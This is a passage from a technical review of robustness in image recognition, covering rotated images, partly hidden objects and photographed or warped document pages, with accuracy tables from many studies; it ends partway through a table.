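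Choosing one rotation of the image before classifying it avoids the need for an equivariant network. A function scores every rotated version of the image, and the classifier receives the version with the lowest score. A photo of a terrier has the same set of rotated versions whether it starts upright or sideways, so the classifier receives the same one either way, unless versions tie for the lowest score. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) uses a small network as the scoring function and scores all the versions in parallel.

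If a canonicaliser chooses the wrong orientation, such as turning every terrier upside down, the labels will be consistent but often wrong. To avoid this, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, trained the canonicaliser to leave ordinary photographs unrotated. They added a penalty, −log p(e), where p(e) is the probability that the canonicaliser assigns to no rotation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two networks pretrained on ImageNet. "Eight angles" is the average over all multiples of 45 degrees.

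| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50, upright | ResNet-50, eight angles | Transformer, upright | Transformer, eight angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotations only | 85.84% | 44.86% | 87.91% | 55.87% |
| Augmentation, any angle | 80.21% | 74.12% | 82.59% | 78.39% |
| Augmentation, the eight angles | 83.00% | 79.72% | 83.45% | 80.08% |
| Canonicaliser, no penalty | 78.50% | 77.52% | 80.86% | 80.48% |
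| Canonicaliser with penalty | 83.44% | 82.09% | 84.27% | 83.61% |

The fairest comparison is with augmentation using the same eight angles, which scored 2.4 points lower than the penalised canonicaliser on rotated images for ResNet-50 and 3.5 points lower for the transformer. On STL10, another set of photographs, the gap for ResNet-50 was only 0.06 points, and the canonicaliser was 1.3 points worse on upright images. However, a canonicaliser adds little to the size or running time of a large model. For SAM, a model that outlines objects, it increased the number of weights by 0.3% and the running time by 7.3%.

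### Canonicalisation without training

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoCAL, a "vary and rank" method that uses models that have already learned what photographs usually look like. FoCAL generates rotated versions of the picture, scores each one and passes the most typical to the classifier. Lower scores mean a more typical picture. One score comes from CLIP and is low when the picture matches one label much better than the average label. Another comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion and is low when the generator can accurately predict noise that the software has added to the picture. For ImageNet, Singhal and colleagues used only the CLIP score, with eight angles.

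| ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, no correction | 73.3% | 79.4% | 77.1% |
| Upright, FoCAL | 64.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Random angle, no correction | 49.0% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Random angle, FoCAL | 62.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Random angle, true angle known | 70.8% | 77.4% | 75.3% |

FoCAL recovers much of the accuracy lost on rotated pictures, but it lowers accuracy on upright ones by turning some of them needlessly. With ResNet-50 it gains 13.4 points on pictures at random angles and loses 8.9 on upright ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of the pictures are at random angles. With CLIP the break-even point is about 22%, a share that few photo collections reach.

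Correcting only the pictures that seem to need it can reduce the damage. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, score a picture by how unlike the training data it is, and correct it only if the score exceeds a threshold and a turned version scores lower. This kept most of the accuracy on untouched images but missed some turned ones. Of the roughly twenty scores they compared, the best measured the distance between the picture's internal features and those of stored training examples. On rotated objects pasted onto new backgrounds, using such a score raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, compared with 54.9% when the network's predictions were averaged over 16 turned copies.

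### Is plain augmentation good enough?

When developers can retrain the model and know which rotations to expect, augmentation is hard to improve on. Lindner and colleagues tested several methods on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, after randomly rotating, scaling and skewing the characters.

| Method | Original characters | Transformed characters |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 83.2% | 82.1% |
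| Equivariant network | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| Learned canonicaliser | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| Canonicalisation without training | 64.4% | 56.1% |

The equivariant network did best, but by less than two points. The training-free method did far worse and is mainly useful for models that nobody can retrain. It also takes more computation to run. Lindner and colleagues allowed about 60 evaluations per image, and FoCAL takes about eight times the usual computation for eight angles, or 56 times with five steps of Stable Diffusion. In a small trial by Singhal and colleagues, a network reached 72% on rotated CIFAR-10 images with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCAL and 73.2% with both.

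Some of the advantage of symmetric models comes from the extra computation they do on each picture. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compared a model trained with augmentation to a symmetric model that averages its output over rotated copies. The augmented model never reached the target performance on its own, but it matched the symmetric model once the researchers averaged its outputs in the same way. The voting method of Engstrom and colleagues works on a similar principle. The 2026 result does not cover group-convolutional networks, whose inner layers are also equivariant.

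Augmentation also makes a network only partly equivariant. *SEIS* (2026) found that it raised a measure of equivariance inside a network from about 0.45 to 0.62. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging the weights from several points in training brings an augmented network closer to equivariance, and improves equivariance more than general performance.

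The best evidence on data and computing budgets comes from outside photography. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an equivariant network with an ordinary one on simulated collisions between rigid bodies. Augmentation eventually made up for the ordinary network's greater need for data, but the equivariant network was better at every computing budget tested. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that, for forces between atoms, models with more built-in symmetry improved faster as they grew. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that equivariant models of molecules also improved faster with more data, but augmentation sometimes worked better when data were scarce, where one would expect built-in symmetry to help most. These advantages may be smaller for photographs, which have an upright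 position, unlike molecules. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a 2020 comparison by Quiroga and colleagues that found no advantage for equivariant networks in classifying images.

### The 6 and the 9

Full invariance to rotation can remove information that the task needs. If a 6 turned by 180 degrees is identical to a 9, a classifier that ignores half-turns must give both the same label. Rotated MNIST contains both digits, and error rates below 1% on it suggest that handwritten 6s and 9s usually differ in other ways, such as the curve of the stem, though printed ones may not.

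One remedy is to take the orientation from a larger area. On a receipt, the other characters show which way is up, so software can rotate the whole page without rotating single digits separately. Document pipelines do this with an orientation classifier. Another remedy is to make only part of the network symmetric. *Quick ViTs* follows its equivariant layers with ordinary ones, which can make use of ImageNet photographs being upright. For example, grass is usually at the bottom of a terrier photograph, but a fully invariant network can't use its position. In CIFAR-100 tests by Mondal and colleagues, training ResNet-50 on all angles lowered its accuracy on upright images by 5.6 points, which gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost by ignoring orientation.

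Tissue samples and aerial images have no natural upright orientation, so a recogniser that ignores rotation loses little useful information. Canonicalisers suit such images less well. Kaba and colleagues warn that some biological and astronomical images have no features that identify a natural pose, and that a small change in the input can make a canonicaliser switch to a different pose.

### Pixels, corners and the third dimension

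The proof of equivariance relied on every pixel landing on another pixel. This doesn't happen at angles between quarter-turns, where rotation blends pixels and crops the picture. The last row of the FoCAL table gives a rough measure of the effect on accuracy, which was 1.8 to 2.5 points lower than on untouched pictures even when the software was given the true angle. That probably overstates the loss for real photographs, because the test turned each picture twice, once to tilt it and once to correct it, while a photograph from a tilted camera needs only the correction.

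Group convolutions and planar canonicalisers do not apply when an object turns to show a different side, because no rearrangement of the pixels in a rear view of a bus can produce its front. Singhal and colleagues used TRELLIS, a program that generates a 3D model from one picture, to draw the object from other viewpoints, and used FoCAL to choose among them. On rendered objects, accuracy for the worst viewpoint rose from 12% to 62%.

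Their test on video frames of real objects gives reason for caution. They chose frames in which the classifier had given the right label a probability below 30%, and their method raised accuracy from 5.7% to 49.5%. But rotating the pictures in the plane by a random angle raised it to 38.8%, presumably because almost any change helps on pictures the classifier handles badly. Always using the same view of the generated model gave 45.9%, so choosing the view added less than four percentage points. The process took about 13 seconds per picture.

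Sensors that record points in space, such as laser scanners, avoid the difficulty because turning the object only rotates the data. On ModelNet10, a set of 3D shapes, Lindner and colleagues measured 87.8% accuracy for an equivariant network on both original and turned shapes, compared with 80.1% and 83.9% for one trained with augmentation.

### Learning the symmetry from more data

Larger training sets might make all these designs unnecessary. In the FoCAL table, random rotation lowered ResNet-50's score by 24.3 points, the vision transformer's by 20.6 and CLIP's by 10.1. CLIP learned from a far larger collection of pictures. The models differ in other ways, but the trend fits the earlier finding that Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised nearly all turned objects in one test. CLIP still gained 6.9 points when the picture was turned back before recognition.

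Built-in symmetry may also remain useful for its efficiency. When *Quick ViTs* replaced a transformer's equivariant first layer with an unrestricted one that could in principle have learned the same symmetry, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.4%.

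## What happens when part of the object is hidden?

Unlike noise, a ball in front of a terrier's muzzle completely hides part of the dog and adds misleading visual evidence. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the second effect in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* with a cat that covers part of the target. The cat activates filters that respond to fur, which distorts the responses to the target. A plain black mask has no texture, so it should activate fewer misleading filters.

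### Vehicles behind other objects

Zhu and colleagues compared people and convolutional networks on 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes. Each picture has two to four unrelated objects, such as animals or furniture, pasted over the vehicle. These objects hide 60% to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures. The researchers trained the networks only on uncovered vehicles because no training set could include every way of covering one. The 25 people had unlimited time to type the name of the object inside a red box.

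| | Uncovered | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| Two-stage voting model | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| People | not tested | 93.3% |

The score for people is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 typed answers because they matched either none of the five vehicle types or more than one. Counting them all as mistakes would lower the score to about 73%. That is too harsh, because some of the answers may have been vague rather than wrong, and people did not know there were only five options. But even 73% is higher than any model's score in the table.

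Zhu and colleagues' voting model detects parts such as wheels and number plates. Each detected part then counts as a vote for a vehicle type, depending on its position. A version that ignored positions scored 58.9% on the covered pictures, eight points less than the full model, so the layout of the visible parts is useful evidence when other parts are hidden.

### Occlusion in ordinary video

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested models newer than AlexNet and VGG-16 on occlusion that occurred naturally. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), contains about 88,000 pictures in 23 categories, cropped from videos. Each object is uncovered, up to 50% hidden or more than 50% hidden. The researchers trained the models only on uncovered objects. Twenty people each labelled 200 pictures from a subset of 552, using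 menus that began with broad questions so that they didn't have to remember all 23 categories.

| | Uncovered | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

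Swin and DeiT are vision transformers, and Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures. CompositionalNet, explained below, is a network designed to recognize partly hidden objects.

Swin came within three percentage points of people at every level of occlusion. The subset has 184 pictures per level, so the gap of 2.8 points for heavily hidden objects amounts to about five pictures. Kassaw and colleagues left out small and blurry pictures, setting the size and blur limits so that the best models would score about 90% on uncovered objects. Swin therefore might not match people as closely on distant or blurred objects.

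Accuracy fell at about the same rate for every model, so a model's score on uncovered objects largely predicted its score on partly hidden ones. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no model had an advantage specific to occlusion, and that improving accuracy on uncovered objects should also improve it on partly hidden ones.

### Missing patches and scattered cover

Vision transformers' lead in IRUO fits an earlier result. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs. With half of the 196 patches missing, ResNet-50 was right 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many weights, scored 70%. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the picture missing. Attention maps suggest this is because the transformer's later layers drew mostly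 on the patches that remained.

This test suits transformers unusually well because the black patches match the model's grid, so every patch is either intact or completely blank. A convolutional filter slides across the borders and picks up many artificial edges, which may explain why ResNet-50's accuracy fell so sharply. When Kassaw and colleagues hid more than half of each object with black boxes, ResNet-50 still scored 54.0%, although it had only 23 categories to choose from. Accuracy also depends on training. *MixPro* (2023) changed how training pictures were combined, which made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of patch removal.

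Transformers lose much of this advantage when the hidden areas are smaller than their patches. If a picture is divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, hiding half of the pixels as whole patches leaves 98 patches intact, but hiding the same number of single pixels at random leaves gaps in practically every patch. Hiding even 1% of the pixels at random would leave only about 8% of the patches (0.99²⁵⁶) intact.

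*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) compares scattered and solid cover directly. The test pictures show 18 types of military vehicle under flat grey cover in five patterns, from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%. "Snow" consists of dots one to three pixels wide, and "rain" of near-vertical streaks. The other patterns are a solid area that spreads from the left, six vertical bars, and random squares of a ten-by-ten grid. The score is the normalised area under the curve:

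NAUC = average accuracy over all levels of cover / accuracy without cover.

| Model | Accuracy without cover | Snow | Rain | Solid area | Bars | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core, transformer | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% |

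At 80% cover, the accuracy of PE-Core, a newer CLIP-type model, fell by 21.6 percentage points under the bars and 60.2 under the rain. All the cover was the same grey, so the difference must come from the pattern. The two CLIP models were equally accurate without cover and similar under the solid area, but the transformer did much better under snow and rain. Van Woerden and colleagues explain that scattered cover disrupts the small areas of the image that early convolutional layers depend on, while attention can use the whole image from the start. The test set has only about 30 pictures per vehicle type, and grey dots are a crude imitation of snow, so the exact figures may not hold in real weather.

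Kassaw and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared Swin with people. Swin did nearly as well as people under heavy solid cover, but fell about nine points behind when the cover was a grid or slanted lines. Small squares also did more harm when they were four pixels wide or less than when they were eight or more. Swin's patches are typically four pixels wide. Only five people took part in each of these two experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

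Foliage produces fragmented cover outdoors, but an object moving behind it shows different fragments in each video frame. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, use this to rebuild the object:

1. A program guesses the object's speed and direction and shifts the frames so that the object stays in one place.
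2. It averages the shifted frames and measures the contrast of the result. A wrong guess blurs the object and lowers the contrast.
3. It adjusts the guess until the contrast is as high as possible.
4. An ordinary classifier labels the averaged picture.

With about 90% cover, this reduced the classification error by 68%. In synthetic videos with that much cover, on average 84% of the object was visible in at least one frame, so most of what was hidden in one frame could be seen in others. The program assumes that the object moves steadily in one direction at a constant distance, an assumption that would not hold for a dog that turns around.

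### Black squares as a stand-in for real objects

Many experiments hide part of the object with black or grey squares because they are easy to make and cover an exactly known area. Success on these images may not carry over to objects hidden behind other real objects. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet with a Hopfield network, a memory that stores the features of uncovered objects and uses them to restore incomplete ones. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks covered the object, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% when real objects did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a mask only suppresses some features, while a real object also activates wrong ones, which makes the original pattern harder to recover. They also suggest that the memory may have been too small for their more complex pictures.

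Kassaw and colleagues made the same comparison for newer models by artificially covering parts of fully visible objects in IRUO pictures. The table shows accuracy on the full test set when more than half of the object is hidden.

| Model | Real occlusion | Black boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 59.4% | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| DeiT | 57.4% | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Original vision transformer | 47.7% | 25.8% | 35.4% |
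| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| VGG-16 | 43.0% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Swin scores 19 points higher with black boxes than with real occlusion, and its lead over ResNet-50 is about 24 points instead of 12. Black boxes have the opposite effect on the original vision transformer. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, since naturally hidden objects may also be in more crowded scenes.

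Kassaw and colleagues still consider artificial occlusion good enough for ranking models, because the rankings were consistent across types of occlusion in a statistical test. But the test only rules out random rankings. The original vision transformer ranked 11th of 14 under real occlusion and last under black boxes, so artificial occlusion seems suitable for detecting large differences between models but not for predicting accuracy in use.

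The colour of the cover also affects recognition. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, put horizontal stripes over 80 photographs and showed them for 150 milliseconds each to 165 people, who then judged whether a second picture showed the same kind of object. They were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes in a colour from the surrounding scene. Most transformers were also less accurate with the scene colours. Older convolutional networks did worst with black, so a test with black stripes would exaggerate their errors on cover that blends into the scene. A ResNet trained with cover in colours from each picture did better on both covered and uncovered images than one trained with neutral cover.

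Even a stated percentage of cover can be misleading. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested a model that estimates which way an object faces. A black rectangle covered an increasing share of the box around the object. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% at 40% cover, then to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%. The same model scored 63.0% on another test set, where occlusion was 60% to 80%.

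### Training on covered pictures

Cutout is a data augmentation method that blanks out random squares in training pictures. Hide-and-Seek, a related method, divides each picture into a grid and blanks out random cells. Both should discourage a network from relying on one easy detail, such as a cat's face, but neither had improved accuracy on ImageNet. This is perhaps unsurprising, because ImageNet's test photographs mostly show the whole object, so learning to recognize partly hidden objects would help little.

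Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, traced the problem to the training procedure. Networks learn from batches of pictures, and each picture normally appears once in a batch, either covered or uncovered. ResNet-50 trained this way mostly scored below its usual 76.40%, even when half of the pictures were uncovered. When they put a covered and an uncovered copy of each picture in the same batch, accuracy rose to 77.02% with Hide-and-Seek and 77.25% with six Cutout squares. Using two uncovered copies brought no improvement. AlexNet gained almost nothing from Hide-and-Seek, which suggests that only more capable networks benefit.

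Another of their experiments suggests that the covering itself matters less. With four differently cropped copies of each picture in a batch, ResNet-50 scored 77.71% without Cutout and 77.82% with it. Most of the benefit may therefore come from training on several versions of a picture together. All the test photographs were uncovered, so the results don't show whether the networks became better at recognising hidden objects.

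Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of Cutout using photographs of vehicles behind real objects. It raised VGG-16's accuracy from 63.0% to 75.3% on vehicles that were 60% to 80% hidden, but only from 99.1% to 99.3% on uncovered ones. A test on uncovered vehicles alone would have shown almost none of the benefit. CutPaste, which pastes a variety of boxes and objects over the training pictures, raised accuracy on the heavily hidden vehicles to 80.8%. There were only 73 pictures of heavily hidden vehicles, so each one counts for 1.4 percentage points.

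The benefit does not appear in every test. CutMix, which replaces part of a picture with a piece of another, slightly lowered accuracy on heavily hidden IRUO objects, from 59.4% to 58.1% for Swin and from 49.6% to 48.0% for ResNeXt-50. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) got their best object detection results by training on images of both covered and uncovered objects. They also improved detection by using the background scene to judge which objects were likely.

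Retraining a model on clean pictures for a new task can make it appear less robust. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a CLIP-type model on their vehicles. Its accuracy without cover rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, while its NAUC under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Much of that fall occurred because NAUC divides average accuracy under snow by clean accuracy, which had risen. The average itself was about 30% both before and after. Retraining the whole model raised it to about 42%. Retraining only the last layer still did some harm, lowering accuracy at 30% snow cover from 49.1% to 43.1%.

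### Object or occluder?

Kortylewski and colleagues also redesigned the network itself. For each position in the picture, their CompositionalNet considers whether the object or something in front of it better explains the features there:

1. An ordinary convolutional network, VGG-16, produces a list of features for every position p.
2. The model compares these features with a dictionary of common patterns, which often correspond to parts such as tyres. This gives a likelihood L(p,k) for each pattern k.
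3. An object model for each category computes E(p) = Σ_k α(p,k) L(p,k). The weights α describe which patterns usually occur at that position in pictures of the category.
4. Five occluder models, learned from pictures without the target objects, compute Σ_k β(k) L(p,k), each with its own weights β. The largest result is O(p). The weights do not depend on position, because an occluder can be anywhere.
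5. The category's score is the sum over all positions of max(E(p), O(p)).

Each category has four object models for different viewpoints, and the model uses the highest-scoring one. The likelihoods in this example are invented. The ball in front of the terrier's muzzle resembles an owl's round face.

| | Ears | Muzzle, behind ball | Coat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier model alone | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
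| Owl model alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Occluder model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Terrier or occluder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Owl or occluder | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The ball makes "owl" the highest-scoring label when there is no occluder model. Adding one stops the hidden muzzle from lowering the terrier model's score, so "terrier" scores highest. The positions where the occluder model has the higher value also form a map of the occluder.

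On vehicles 60% to 80% hidden by real objects, the best CompositionalNet scored 86.3% after training only on pictures of uncovered objects, compared with 63.0% for VGG-16. With CutPaste, the scores rose to 90.4% and 80.8%. In IRUO, however, CompositionalNet came last of the models in the earlier table, even on uncovered objects. Kassaw and colleagues attribute this to IRUO's greater variety of scenes and categories. The objects' shape may also matter, because a car's wheels stay in much the same place relative to its body, while a cat can curl up in ways that four object models per category may not cover.

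### Predicting the missing part

Masked pretraining hides parts of unlabelled pictures and trains a network to predict the hidden parts from the rest. The network is then trained for a specific task, such as classification. Because it has already been trained on incomplete pictures, it might be better at recognising partly hidden objects. Van Woerden and colleagues recommend masked pretraining for this reason, but did not test it separately.

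*OccJEPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to video by treating real occlusion as a mask. The model outlines the hidden part of an object. Its score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. In three example sequences with an average of 70% to 97% of the object hidden, *OccJEPA* scored between 0.29 and 0.55, while an earlier method, Diffusion-VAS, scored at most 0.04. These are selected examples, and outlining an object is different from naming it, so they are only indirect evidence that masked pretraining helps classifiers.

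### Vision-language models and hidden objects

A vision-language model can also answer questions about things that are completely out of sight. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, asked such models to count objects arranged in a regular pattern, such as cups in a four-by-four grid, when a black box covered some of them. The test has 924 photographs and 1,250 simple drawings. For a true count y and an answer a, the error is

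100 × |y − a| / (y + a),

averaged over all pictures. In one photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o counted 18 visible caps, added five hidden ones and answered 23, an error of 4/42, or 9.5%.

To find the cause of the errors, Pothiraj and colleagues gave the models extra help with the covered photographs. They either supplied the objects' coordinates as text or had an image generator paint over the box.

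| Average error | No box | Box | Box, visible coordinates given | Box, all coordinates given | Box painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34% | 14.75% | 9.20% | 2.93% | 15.89% |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96% | 29.33% | 17.70% | 9.62% | 22.64% |
| InternVL2 | 26.17% | 32.90% | 25.13% | 17.48% | 31.12% |

People had an error of 3.79% when counting objects in a sample of 100 photographs where a box hid some of the objects. Most of GPT-4o's error came from counting itself, since it did almost as badly without the box. The box added ten percentage points to Qwen2-VL's error. Every model did better when given the objects' coordinates, even if it got only those of the visible objects and still had to work out how many were hidden. Using an image generator to fill in the hidden area helped less because the generator sometimes failed to continue the pattern.

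On the drawings, errors depended more on how many objects were hidden than on how many there were in total. The models also tended to answer with familiar numbers. GPT-4o often answered 8, 9, 10 or 12, and Qwen2-VL often answered 5 or 10. All these models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 perform.

*Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) suggests that vision-language models can still confuse an object with whatever covers it (the occluder). Its method uses such a model to describe the hidden part of an object so that other software can restore it. The model often described details of the occluder as well. Masking the occluder but preserving its shape helped the model tell the two apart, even when they overlapped heavily.

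Knowledge of what objects normally look like can help a model infer a hidden part, but it can also lead the model to report a part that does not exist. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests this with pictures of objects that lack an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines, and finds that models often report the part as visible. They do much better when the missing thing is less essential, such as a toothbrush from a bathroom. The paper's explanation is that bathrooms without toothbrushes are probably common in the training data, while an aeroplane without engines conflicts with almost everything the model has learned about aeroplanes.

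## How well do document readers cope with turned, warped and photographed pages?

A document reader has to recognise characters and keep them in the right order and the right table cells. A slight tilt that hardly affects the recognition of a dog in a photograph can therefore spoil the reading of a page. People often scan pages sideways, photograph them from an angle, or don't flatten the paper first.

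### Pages turned the wrong way

*Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse document readers perform when a page has the wrong orientation. Its test, OCR-Rotation-Bench, has 1,863 images. Of these, 897 are in English: 347 scanned receipts, 500 computer-generated pages and 50 scanned forms. The other 966 are pages in 11 Indian languages from Wikisource, an online library whose volunteers have checked the transcripts. For the reading tests, the researchers turned the receipts and generated pages by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the forms and Indian-language pages by multiples of 30 degrees.

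They also trained a classifier to find the angle, so that software can turn the page back before another model reads it:

1. Software cuts the image into several crops.
2. A vision transformer, taken from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision model, converts each crop into a list of numbers.
3. The classifier averages these lists into one list h and computes twelve scores, W₂φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a smooth function that suppresses negative values and the other symbols are learned weights.
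4. The highest score gives the angle, and software turns the page back by that amount.

The classifier has about 304 million weights and takes half a second per page on a powerful graphics processor. It chose the correct angle out of twelve for 96.71% of the Indian-language pages and 98% of the forms. With only four angles to choose from, it made 27 errors on the 847 receipts and generated pages. Most of the errors were on pages with wide margins or off-centre text. In some cases it confused 90 degrees with 270, as vision-language models did in RotBench.

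The table shows what share of four fields on each receipt each reader got right. Tesseract and docTR are conventional OCR programs, and the others are vision-language models.

| Reader | Upright | Turned | Turned, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 49.0% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | 63.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3% | 47.8% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 60.7% |
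| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% |

The damage is worse than the middle column shows, because a quarter of the receipts in it weren't turned at all. If docTR had read those as well as usual and got nothing from the rest, it would have scored 64.5/4, or 16.1%. It actually scored 15.6%, so it evidently got almost nothing from receipts that were sideways or upside down. The same calculation shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 41% of the fields right on the turned receipts.

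Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Goswami and colleagues suggest that it handles rotation internally. However, it made more errors at the finer angles. On the forms, its word-level error rose from 35.0% upright to 53.7% turned, and fell to 33.3% after correction. On the Indian-language pages, its error rose from 35.0% to 66.4%, and correction lowered it only to 53.7%. The classifier is unlikely to be the reason for this incomplete recovery, because on the same pages correction lowered Llama 4 Maverick's error from 93.0% to 47.0%, almost its upright level of 46.7%.

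Finding a few facts on a turned page is also easier than transcribing all of it. Nanonets-OCR-s, a specialist parser, lost only eight percentage points on the turned receipts, but its word-level error rose from 2.6% to 44.1% on the generated pages, where it had to write out the full text.

Correcting the orientation first therefore takes little extra work and is usually worthwhile. But the classifier can choose only multiples of 30 degrees, so even the best choice could leave a page tilted by as much as 15 degrees. The test includes no pages at angles between those multiples.

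### Photographing a page and flattening it again

A camera held at an angle does more than turn the page. If the paper is flat, the point (u, v) on the page appears in the photograph at

x = (au + bv + c) / (gu + hv + 1),  y = (du + ev + f) / (gu + hv + 1).

The division makes the far side of the page smaller, so parallel lines of text converge. Unwarping software reverses this distortion. For a flat page, the software can calculate the eight numbers a to h from the positions of the four corners alone, then use them to find where each point of the flat page lies in the photograph. No such simple formula describes curled or crumpled paper, so a trained model typically has to estimate the position of each point separately.

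In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much unwarping helps. They made 1,381 photographed versions of 981 pages from OmniDocBench by simulating a photograph of every page in software and taking real photographs of 100 pages under four conditions each. They then used a commercial service to unwarp all the photographs. The table gives the error on English pages, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst).

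| Model | Original | Photographed | Unwarped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| MonkeyOCR | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| olmOCR 2 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.5 | 69.6 | 41.1 |

The first four models are specialist parsers and the last three are general vision-language models. Across all eleven models tested, photographs raised error by an average of about 26 points for specialists and 18 for general models. The increase varied widely between models, from 3.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33.1 for Kimi-VL.

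Unwarping removed between 78% and 88% of the added error on English pages for every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little added error to remove. On Chinese pages it removed only 41% to 69%. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining error to uneven light and blur, which flattening the page does not fix. Blur could also explain the difference between the languages, because Chinese characters often have more fine strokes that it can merge.

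The benefit of unwarping is probably a little smaller than these results suggest. The commercial service appears to crop and enhance pictures as well as flatten them, so some of the improvement may come from removing the background or sharpening the text. Also, most of the photographs were simulated, and simulated bends may be easier for software to undo than real creases.

### The same pages captured in five ways

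Real5-OmniDocBench, the test by Cui and colleagues, uses only real captures. The researchers reproduced all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench version 1.5 on paper or on screens and captured each page under five conditions:

- Scanning, including some slanted, stapled, bound and poorly copied pages.
- Warping, with paper that was folded, rolled, crumpled, dog-eared or curved like an open book.
- Photographs of a monitor, laptop, tablet or phone screen.
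- Difficult lighting, such as dim light, a shadow, a colour cast or a flash.
- Skew, with the camera tilted in one or more directions, sometimes severely.

The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) adds results for a newer parser, a model with 0.8 billion weights trained on about 170 million samples. In this test, a separate program marked the regions of each page, and the model read them one by one. Higher scores are better.

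| Model | Scanned | Warped | Screen | Lighting | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
| Marker | 70.3 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 41.3 |
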